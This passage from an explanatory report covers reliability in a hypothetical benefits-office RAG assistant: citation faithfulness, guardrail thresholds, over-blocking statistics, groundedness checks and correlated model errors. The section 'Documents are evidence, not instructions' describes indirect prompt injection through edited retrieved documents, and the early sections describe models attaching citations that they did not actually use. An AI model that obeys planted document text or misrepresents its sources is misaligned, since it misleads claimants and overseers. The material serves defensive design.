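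A cited passage may not support the sentence it is attached to, which a reader can discover by opening it. A passage may also support the sentence even though the model didn't use it, because a model can write from memory and then attach whichever passage looks close enough. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training that rewarded search agents for correct answers didn't reduce the rate.

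A citation is unfaithful if the model wrote the sentence from memory, even when the cited page supports it. This may do the claimant no harm while the page and the model's memory agree. But if the office updates a deadline and the model still writes the old one, the answer will cite a page that contradicts it. Testers can look for this problem by changing the deadline in a copy of the retrieved passage and checking whether the answer changes to match.

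### Error rates in legal and medical tools

The first well-known measurement of these faults in commercial products came from law. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading legal research tools that used RAG. According to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), the tools produced false or unsupported statements (hallucinations) over 17% of the time.

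The products in the Stanford study, and the models behind them, have since changed. Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI tools essential for attorneys* advertises clarifying questions to the lawyer and research notes that show each step. LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) describes a blind comparison on 210 legal research questions, published by the testing company Vals AI in October 2025. Three legal tools and ChatGPT scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, against 71% for lawyers. The legal tools did better than ChatGPT on the authority of their sources, 76% to 70%. But the three largest platforms, Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex, did not take part, so the comparison can't show how far the products in the Stanford study have improved.

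Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, looked more closely at how answers fail in eight research systems, which paired two search methods with four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5. They asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code, then split each answer into separate claims and checked each one. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, usually just one. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer on data protection. Only 1.5% of those claims were faulty, but a fifth of the answers contained at least one faulty claim. Longer answers leave out less, but each added claim increases the chance that the answer contains an error.

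The lowest figure, 8% for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, is probably an underestimate. Counting only contradicted claims gives 16.6% of answers for the same system, although this narrower count should never be higher than the broader one. The two counts presumably compare the claims with different references, such as the retrieved passages in one case and the model answer in the other.

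Questions with false premises were especially difficult. One asked how the regulation requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't require. GPT-5 with keyword search made no faulty claims on the 13 such questions in the main set, but when a legal expert wrote 142 new questions, it gave faulty answers to about 31% of those with false premises. Claimants will often ask questions like this ("Which form do I use to get my month's extension?"), and 13 test questions are far too few to show that an assistant handles them.

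The best recent evidence on professional products comes from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised July 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested four clinical RAG tools and 20 recent general and medical models. They began with 100 cases based on real written requests from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action for benefit and harm. They also made 1,000 variants by changing details that should not affect the advice. A language model then matched each system's recommendations to the ratings, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

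Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant difference among them. AMBOSS, which makes one of the four, nevertheless announced in a press release, *Independent benchmark* (2026), that its product ranks first. The clinical tools also handled the irrelevant changes better than general models did.

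More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Comparing each sentence of an answer with its source can't reveal omissions, because there is no sentence to check, so Wu and colleagues had to write down in advance what a good answer should contain. They acknowledge that their strict grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, so the true share may be lower. They also found that asking for completeness helped the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because the clinical tools' instructions were already carefully tuned.

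Rankings of such tools depend heavily on whose questions the testers use. A study from NYU Langone in June 2026 found that general models beat OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. The same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported a test in which 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, with a win rate 25 percentage points above its loss rate. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed it, and the 620 main questions came from its own users. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Each kind of tool therefore did best on questions that doctors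 had first put to that kind of tool. A benefits office should give little weight to either ranking and test the tools on its own claimants' questions.

### Asking, answering in part and declining

Instead of giving a full answer, the assistant can ask the claimant a question when one fact about her would decide the matter, such as "Do you also receive a disability payment?" Answering takes her a few seconds and may prevent the omission described above. This works only if the retrieved passages include the exception, since otherwise nothing would prompt the question. Too many questions will also drive people away, so the assistant should ask only when the reply could change the answer.

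If the passages answer only part of the question, the assistant can give that part and say what they don't cover. It might explain the earnings limit and the ten-day deadline, then add that the guidance doesn't cover people who receive both payments and offer to refer the claimant to a caseworker. It has to be specific about what is missing, because a claimant can't tell which part of her question is unanswered if every answer ends with a general warning that "rules may vary".

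If the passages don't answer the question, the assistant should abstain. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* warns that some measures can discourage this by rewarding a fluent answer with invented citations over a safer abstention. But abstaining can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any system they tested. For example, a claimant who gets no answer on Friday evening may miss her deadline while she waits for the office to open.

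### Trading coverage against errors

Two numbers describe how well an assistant chooses when to answer.

coverage = questions answered / all questions asked

error rate among answered questions = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose the benefits assistant gives each draft a confidence score between 0 and 1 and abstains when the score is below a threshold. The office tries four thresholds on 1,000 test questions, with these invented results.

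| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 72 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 750 | 30 | 75% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |

Each increase in the threshold takes more staff time per error prevented than the one before. Introducing a threshold of 0.5 withholds 100 drafts, of which 48 were wrong. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 withholds another 250, of which only 20 were wrong. At 10,000 messages a week, that last step sends 2,500 more people to caseworkers and prevents 200 wrong answers. If each case takes ten minutes, that is about two hours of staff time per error prevented, compared with about twenty minutes for the first step. This may be worth it for questions about eligibility, where an error can cost someone their rent, but hardly for questions about opening hours, so the office can set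 a different threshold for each.

The trade works only if wrong drafts tend to score lower than right ones. Wu and colleagues write that models can't reliably signal their own uncertainty, so developers often use a separate score, such as how far several drafts agree or how well the passages support the draft. Geissler and colleagues built a classifier that gives the second kind of score. Such a score will be high for a faithful copy of an expired leaflet, so raising the threshold will not remove that error. A conformal guarantee for this threshold would depend on the same conditions as one for retrieval.

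Overall coverage also doesn't show who gets no answer. An assistant with 75% coverage might answer nearly everyone who asks about forms but turn away most people who have both a job and a disability payment, because their cases involve more rules and produce less certain drafts. The office should calculate both numbers separately for such groups and have enough caseworkers for the people the assistant turns away.

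## Guardrails on inputs, outputs and actions

Besides drafts with low confidence scores, the benefits assistant has to stop abusive messages, answers with wrong amounts and tool requests that the user has no right to make. Developers handle these with guardrails, which are checks outside the answering model that block, change or reroute an input, an output or an action. Guardrails can also make mistakes, such as blocking honest questions.

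### Before the model, after it and before an action

| Position | What it reads | What it decides | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The claimant's message, sometimes with earlier ones | Whether to pass the message on, block it or send it elsewhere | How the model would have replied, or what the retrieved passages contain |
| After the model | The draft, usually with the question and passages | Whether to release, change or withhold the draft | Errors in the passages themselves, and most omissions |
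| Before an action | The requested action, its details and the user's permissions | Whether the software carries it out | Whether a permitted action is the right one |

An input filter tends to block too much because it judges a message without knowing how the model would reply. For example, if a claimant writes, "I started a job in March and never told you. Am I in trouble?", a fraud filter may block the message even though the model would have explained how to report the job late. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, attribute over-blocking in models that handle both images and text to this missing information. They propose a classifier that reads the model's internal state and intervenes only when the reply is likely to be harmful. An office that rents its model from a supplier usually can't read that state, but it can block fewer inputs and check the model's draft replies instead.

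A guardrail can also send a message somewhere other than the model, which developers call routing by intent. The benefits office might send general questions to the search step, questions about a person's own payment to a caseworker, and messages from someone in danger to emergency help. The router doesn't check whether the documents contain an answer. It can also miss one purpose of a message that has two, such as a question about housing support from a woman who mentions a violent partner.

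Routing works better when the office defines what the assistant is for. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a test on 2,000 conversation turns, of which 996 were attacks or off-topic requests. The basic guardrail caught 747 of these and wrongly blocked 37 of the 1,004 legitimate turns. With a list of permitted requests, it caught 897 and still wrongly blocked 37, and further iteration raised the number caught to 949. With a list of forbidden requests instead, it caught only 508 and wrongly blocked 87. A list of permitted requests may also work better for a benefits office, since it can list its own services far more easily than everything else people might ask.

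### Rules, classifiers and language models

Fixed rules check for exact patterns and formats. A rule can find a social security number in a message, confirm that every citation points to a retrieved passage, or hold back a draft containing an amount that appears in none of the retrieved passages. Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they don't interpret meaning. A draft that changes a passage's "under $200 a week" to "over $200 a week" passes the last check because the amount still matches.

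Trained classifiers learn from examples that people or other models have labelled. They return a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. They can recognise threats worded in ways that no rule lists, but often miss kinds of harm that their training didn't cover. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four dedicated guards on six public collections of harmful and harmless text. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items.

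A second language model can apply a written policy, which the office can change without retraining a model. It is usually slower and may block far too much harmless work. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) compared guards on such work in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A language model acting as judge blocked 17% to 54% of it, depending on the subject, while Qwen3Guard-8B, a model trained as a guard, blocked none.

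As Qwen3Guard shows, a language model can also serve as a classifier. Many guards are language models trained to write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) describes how to turn the verdict into a score by taking the probability that the model assigns to the verdict's first token. The operator can then adjust the threshold, as with any other classifier.

### Why a good filter blocks so many legitimate users

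Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 messages each week, of which 200 are misuse. Its input filter catches 95% of these 200 and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 9,800.

misuse blocked = 200 × 0.95 = 190

legitimate messages blocked = 9,800 × 0.01 = 98

The filter blocks 288 messages, and 98 of them, or 34%, come from legitimate users. Ten cases of misuse get through. Even with a 1% error rate, the filter blocks this many legitimate messages because they outnumber misuse 49 to 1. If misuse fell to 20 messages a week, the same filter would block 19 of them and about 100 legitimate ones, so 84% of the blocked messages would be legitimate.

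*ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a similar example from email security. A company receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, and its filter catches 90% of the phishing with a 1% false-alarm rate. The filter therefore sends analysts about 500 legitimate emails a day along with 450 phishing emails. Less accurate checks produce a much larger share of false alarms. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that look for bad citations, about 24 of every 25 citations flagged by GPT-5.1 would be false alarms if 2% of citations were bad.

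Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The filter in this table blocks any message that scores above the threshold. The catch rates are invented.

| Threshold | Misuse caught | Misuse missed | Legitimate messages blocked | Legitimate share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 198 (99%) | 2 | 490 (5%) | 71% |
| 0.5 | 190 (95%) | 10 | 98 (1%) | 34% |
| 0.8 | 160 (80%) | 40 | 20 (0.2%) | 11% |

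Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 30 more cases of misuse and blocks 78 more legitimate messages. Lowering it again to 0.3 stops only eight more and blocks another 392. Hu gives a formula for choosing between such settings:

cost = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, and Miss is the share of harmful ones that it lets through. The weight λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the numbers in the table, 0.5 is the best threshold if a miss is between 2.6 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm. That range is wide, so the office doesn't need an exact value for λ, but it does need to judge what a miss would lead to. An insult that reaches a language model does almost no harm, while a request that exposes another claimant's address could put her in danger.

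The office can also use two thresholds, blocking messages with the highest scores and sending doubtful ones to a person. As with the confidence scores for drafts, the benefit depends on how well the scores identify errors. When Hu sent the least confident half of the decisions to reviewers, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for one model, but was still 25% for another.

### What current guardrails miss and over-block

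*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of guardrail models. It tested 18 of them on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of which were unsafe. Four reasoning models, two of them altered to seldom refuse, answered the prompts. This produced 5,000 usable sets, each containing a prompt, the model's reasoning before it answered, and its final answer. Three larger models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote, and human annotators decided the label when no model in the majority could quote evidence for its verdict.

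The researchers scored each guardrail with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Text checked | Average F1, 18 guardrails | Best guardrail | Its F1 | Unsafe text missed | Safe text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 75.8% | PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
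| Reasoning | 66.3% | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 84.3% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Final answer | 70.5% | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 86.1% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

F1 also depends on how common unsafe text is. The county's hypothetical filter has an F1 of 78% when 2% of messages are misuse, but would score 97% on a test where half were. PolyGuard-8B, with its F1 of 91%, would do poorly in the county's conditions. At its error rates, it would catch 181 of the 200 misusers and block 893 legitimate messages, so 83% of the people it blocked would be legitimate users.

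The average scores don't show that the guardrails err in opposite directions. ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-2 flagged far too much safe text, while LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard and OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard mostly erred by missing unsafe text. In one case, however, GPTSafeGuard flagged a harmless exchange about investment products as unqualified financial advice. A benefits office would have to test for this error in particular, because nearly all its questions concern money. The three guardrails that explain their verdicts were also poor at identifying the words that justified those verdicts, so a reviewer can't rely on the explanation to see quickly why a message was blocked.

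The county's real over-blocking rate would probably be lower than 9%, because most questions about forms and payments don't resemble anything dangerous. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports how often five separate guard models blocked ordinary traffic. They blocked 0.2% to 0.6% of the requests in Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions, and 5% to 15% of those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%, although more than half came from a set designed to provoke false alarms. Two more permissive methods rejected one and three, but they also stopped fewer attacks.

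A guardrail's error rate also depends on the text it checks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guardrail trained on one public collection of prompts and tested on that collection and two others. The guardrail wrongly flagged 6% of safe prompts from the first collection, 5% from the second and 40% from the third.

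Careful tuning doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a check on AI agents whose threshold raised no alarm on 192 replies from either of two models. On 192 new legitimate replies from each model, with different request templates and source formats, the check flagged 8% for one model and 36% for the other. For the first model, the higher threshold also cut correct detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. The office should therefore set its threshold using its own claimants' messages and have someone read a sample of the blocked ones every week.

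### Checking an answer against its passages

An output filter can look for unsupported statements as well as harmful ones. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared several such groundedness checks on 2,700 answers, 35% of which contained unsupported content. The table gives the chance that each check ranks a randomly chosen unsupported answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one, where random guessing would score 50%.

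| Check | Correct ranking | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, asked whether anything is unsupported | 66% | 41 ms |
| Classifier trained to mark unsupported phrases | 86% | 81 ms |
| Probe on the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter model | 89% | 198 ms |
| Classifier and probe combined | 92% | at least 198 ms |

The probe is a simple statistical classifier. A separate model processes the passages, question and answer without generating text, and the probe turns that model's internal state into a score. Because the probe doesn't need the answering model's internal state, it works even when that model belongs to a supplier. The first time listed in the table was measured on a different machine, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

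Base rates affect this probe's F1 too. At the default threshold, it was 76% across all the answers but fell to 40% on answers from the two models that made unsupported statements only about 10% of the time. If an office switches to a model that makes fewer unsupported statements, a larger share of its groundedness alarms may therefore be false.

Published scores can overstate these checks' performance in other ways. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that a trained detector scored 99.6% on errors that a model had been told to make, but only 66% to 69% on errors that models made naturally. They also found that a language model asked to judge the answers did about as well as trained detectors. The second finding seems to conflict with the first row of the table, though Rathmayr and colleagues used only small models as judges.

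A check's usefulness depends as much on how it defines an error as on how well it detects one. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) separates statements that contradict the evidence from statements that add details absent from it. A check that looks only for contradictions can pass invented details. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written from retrieved documents scored about 0.90 on a check of this kind, while answers written without documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict.

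Groundedness checks pass errors that come from the passages, such as the expired leaflet's deadline, and they can also misjudge whether the passages support an answer. For example, the method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) can miss a change in certainty, such as "may reduce your payment" becoming "will reduce your payment", and it may flag sound answers when the passages repeat or contradict each other.

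Fixed rules can cover some of these gaps. *AuditKIT* (2026), a testing toolkit, includes model-free checks of whether the documents were current on the date of the decision, whether the user was allowed to read them and whether the numbers are correct. The office could run the first two on every live answer, as long as its documents are labelled accurately.

### Whether the guardrail or the model refused

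The guardrail can block a request, or the model can refuse it because it was trained to. Suppose testers send the benefits assistant 100 harmful requests. The guardrail blocks 40, the model refuses 50 of the remaining 60, and ten succeed. The supplier can truthfully report that the system refused 90%, but the guardrail accounted for only 40 of those 90 refusals, or 44%.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (August 2026) that a guardrail produced anywhere from none to 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on the test setting. Refusals by the guardrail and refusals by the model are easy to count separately, because the guardrail returns a fixed message and the model never receives the blocked request. The log only has to record which part refused.

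The office needs both counts because the guardrail and the model can change independently. If the supplier's next model refuses only 30 of the 60 requests that reach it, the system's total falls from 90 to 70 even though the guardrail works as before. The same record helps when refusals change in public use, as they did on the US government's America.gov. If claimants complain about refusals, an engineer who knows the model caused them will change the model's instructions and leave the filter's threshold alone.

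The share still doesn't show what the guardrail adds, since the model might have refused many of the same requests without it. Testers have to repeat the test with the guardrail switched off. If the model refuses 84 of the 100 on its own, the guardrail has stopped only six more. Testers should make the same comparison with harmless requests, because the guardrail may add many more refusals there than the six it adds for misuse.

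### Documents are evidence, not instructions

Models learn to follow instructions, but they don't reliably distinguish the office's instructions from those in a retrieved passage, because both reach them in the same prompt. If a staff manual contains the sentence "Refer all questions about earnings to the fraud team", the assistant may start sending ordinary claimants there. Someone who can edit a page or upload a file could also deliberately add text to change the assistant's behaviour. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

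An input filter that reads only the claimant's message will miss this text, because it arrives through the search step. The office has to treat every retrieved passage as untrusted data, along with live web pages, claimants' uploads and results from other software. It can limit who adds documents, remove text that human readers can't see, and scan new pages before indexing them. It can also mark where each passage begins and ends and tell the model to use passages only as evidence. These measures reduce the risk, but the marking and the instruction help only if the model follows the instruction.

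Software outside the model should therefore decide what the assistant may do, based on the user's identity and the office's rules, so that nothing written in a passage can grant a permission. The output filter should also treat the model's draft as untrusted, for example by removing links to sites the office hasn't approved.

### Least privilege

No filter stops everything, so the office should plan for attempts that get through. In the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a blog post from the start of a pilot, officials acknowledged that no language model is immune to deliberate manipulation and that manipulation remained possible despite their guardrails. The guardrails on GOV.UK Chat blocked 508 attempts, but that count does not show how many others got through.

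Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. The county's public assistant needs to read published guidance and open a request for a caseworker. If it can do nothing else, the worst likely result from the ten misusers who get past its filter each week is an offensive or false answer on their own screens. If it could also change bank details through an account with access to every claimant's record, any of those ten might redirect someone else's rent money.

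The caseworkers' version needs more access, but the office can still limit it. The assistant can open only the case the caseworker is working on, using her permissions rather than its own. It can draft a letter but not send it. For any change to a payment, the software can set a maximum amount and require the caseworker to confirm.

Permission checks can be more accurate than content filters because they often have a definite right answer. Records can show whether a caseworker may open a file, whereas deciding whether a message is abusive takes judgment. *BACGUARD* (2026), a system that checks access to web applications while they run, used fixed rules for 88% to 90% of its decisions and a language model for the rest. It blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, which puts the true rate of wrong blocks below about 0.22%. The fixed rules on incoming requests missed one case in which a response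 leaked data, but the language model detected it.

Checks on actions can also become too strict. *Parallax* (2026) tested a guardrail for software agents on 50 legitimate actions, such as editing files and sending email. The guardrail blocked none at its default setting and 18 at its strictest. With only 50 actions tested, the true rate of wrongful blocks could still be several percent even at the default. The same system loads no tools for turns that are only conversation, so the agent can't take any actions that the guardrail might block.

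### Delay, and showing an answer while it is being written

Every check adds time or computing cost. Islam and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds per message for a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Their own version, which does the equivalent work without writing it out, took half a second with a short explanation and 0.07 seconds for the verdict alone. *PGuard* reports that running a second large model as a guard can raise the cost of serving each request to as much as 2.7 times the original. Alibaba's guardrail added only 2% to 4% by reading the answering model's internal state instead, but this requires control of that model.

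A system can save computation by running a fast check on everything and a slow one only on what the fast check flags. In the county's case, the slow check would process 288 messages a week instead of 10,000. If it cleared 80 of the 98 legitimate messages and wrongly cleared five of the 190 cases of misuse, the system would block 203 messages, only 9% of them legitimate. When *PGuard*'s developers tried this on answers to simple instructions, the first check flagged 0.215% of them and the second reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. The second check can't catch anything the first one missed, and it helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes.

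Checking a finished answer conflicts with showing it word by word as the model writes it. If an answer takes eight seconds to write and the system shows it as it is written, a claimant can start reading almost at once, but she may see an error before the check can catch it. If the system holds the answer back until the check is complete, she waits more than eight seconds before seeing any text.

Some guardrails check an answer while the model is generating it. *PGuard* can score the text every ten tokens, and in a replay of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. This result is for harmful content, which often appears early. A wrong deadline can appear in the last sentence, and a check can't establish that an answer has left out the exception for disability payments until the answer is finished.

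The office could release the answer one sentence at a time, first checking the amounts and dates in each sentence against the passages. This shortens the wait but still can't catch omissions. For questions about eligibility, payments and deadlines, the office should hold the whole answer until the check is complete and show a short message explaining the wait. Answers about opening hours can appear as the model writes them.

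## How faults combine and spread

Even if the benefits office knows the error rate of every part of its assistant, it may still not know how often claimants receive wrong answers. That depends on how the errors combine, and mainly on whether the parts tend to fail on the same questions.

### Multiplying the parts

In a series system, every part has to work for the whole to work. If the parts fail independently, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the reliability of the system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts:

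R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Seven parts that each work 99% of the time make a system that works about 93% of the time. Out of 10,000 messages, about 680 would go wrong somewhere.

Suppose the search step and the reranker supply the right passages for 95% of questions, and the model then answers 96% of those questions correctly. Over 10,000 questions, this gives

correct drafts = 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 9,120

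The other 880 drafts are wrong, 500 because of retrieval and 380 because of the model. Counting every draft written from the wrong passages as an error is a little too strict. *IRB* (2026) tested RAG systems on automatically generated questions and found that correctness dropped sharply when retrieval failed, but that models often recognised irrelevant passages and declined to answer.

An output check then catches 70% of the wrong drafts and mistakenly withholds 3% of the correct ones.

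| | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 8,846 | 264 | 9,110 |
| Withheld | 274 | 616 | 890 |

The check lowers the error rate from 8.8% to 2.9% among the answers claimants see, but it makes 890 people wait for a caseworker.

### When the check shares the fault

The figure of 264 depends on the check catching retrieval errors as easily as model errors. A groundedness check catches them less easily because it relies on the same bad passages as the model. Suppose it catches 70% of the model errors but only 10% of the retrieval errors.

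| Source of the error | Wrong drafts | Released if the check catches 70% of both | Released if the check shares the bad passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 500 | 150 | 450 |
| Model | 380 | 114 | 114 |
| Total | 880 | 264 | 564 |

More than twice as many wrong answers now reach claimants. The office may not notice, because withheld drafts fall from 890 to 590, which looks like an improvement.

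In engineering, a common cause is a single fault that makes several parts fail together. Here, it is the bad passage. Shared text can also disturb other guardrails. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that adding harmless retrieved documents changed safety filters' verdicts on about 11% of harmful requests and 8% of responses.

Wrong answers usually seem to come with sources attached. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial products on 3,000 answers each. Excluding questions that the documents deliberately didn't cover, one product gave 64 wrong answers, 98% of them with retrieved sources, and another gave 70, 100% of them with retrieved sources. An office therefore can't treat the presence of a source as a sign that the answer is right. These figures don't prove that retrieval caused the errors, since most correct answers probably had sources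 too.

In the second table, even a check that caught every model error would remove only 114 of the 564 wrong answers. Suppose instead that the office adds a second check, which compares amounts and deadlines with a short table that its benefits specialists update by hand. This check can catch retrieval errors because it doesn't depend on the index. If it catches 60% of those that remain, it removes 270 wrong answers.

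Overlapping failures make a check less useful, but they can reduce the number of wrong answers when components run in a chain. Suppose the search fails on 500 of the 10,000 questions, including all 400 that the model would get wrong even with the right passages. Then only 500 drafts are wrong instead of 880, because a question that both components fail on still produces only one wrong draft. The office can't tell from separate component scores how much the failures overlap, so it has to test the components together.

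### Models that make the same mistakes

The office might buy its checking model from a different company than its answering model, hoping that the two will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models would be wrong on 50 of 10,000 claims if their errors were unrelated, and on as many as 500 if the weaker model also got wrong every claim that the better model did.

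Gorbett and his co-authors tested 15 open models on five collections of true and false claims. When they judged each model's beliefs from its internal state, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. In the example above, that difference would reduce the shared errors from 285 to 220, still more than four times the 50 expected if errors were independent. In the tests, both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With a second way of reading the internal state, the figure was higher for different families. An office should therefore choose a checking model mainly for its accuracy on benefits questions, and give less weight to who made it.

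Some of these shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. The researchers gave each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, this test can't distinguish them from two models that answer correctly.

Two models that get the same question wrong tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer,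 with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These models are now old, but newer ones probably still share errors, because the more accurate models in the study made more similar mistakes.

Adding more models helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in such a panel as

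effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, the best single model 71.8%, and nine independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Human readers disagree about some of these pairs, so a few of the 51 may have more than one defensible answer.

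The pattern is similar for law, which is closer to the county's questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. No way of combining models can help when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models were wrong on 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test but on none of 130 science questions, so an office would have to measure this rate on its own material.

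In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Out of a million test inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The county's guidance has a similar role to the specification, so three models may all misread the same unclear paragraph.

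Majority voting still helped in this experiment. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131. Ron and his co-authors compare a vote with an average program, whereas Kohli compares it with the best single model, which may explain much of the difference between their conclusions. An office may gain from a vote if it doesn't know which of three models is best on its questions, but once it has tested them, it may do as well with the best one.

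### What 150 incidents show

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, examines how such faults arise and spread in working systems. It uses 150 incident reports, 97 of them from public accounts and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building such systems. The other 53 were anonymised company reports, dated January 2024 to December 2025. Each incident involved at least two AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted an engineer on call. The study left out failures such as cloud outages unless the system's own design had made them worse.

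Two researchers independently coded each report for where the failure began, how it spread, how and when someone detected it, and what caused it. They grouped the failures into 23 types in five categories. After two rounds of resolving differences, their agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
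|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | Outdated or mismatched embeddings |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | Invented statements when passages are irrelevant |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | One slow tool delaying everything else |
| Orchestration (the software that coordinates the parts) | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries |
| Integration (data passing between parts) | 24 | 16.0% | Data of the wrong type |

The shares are based on incidents that someone noticed, explained and wrote down, so they don't measure how often each kind of failure happens. Public issue trackers probably contain more software bugs than wrong answers.

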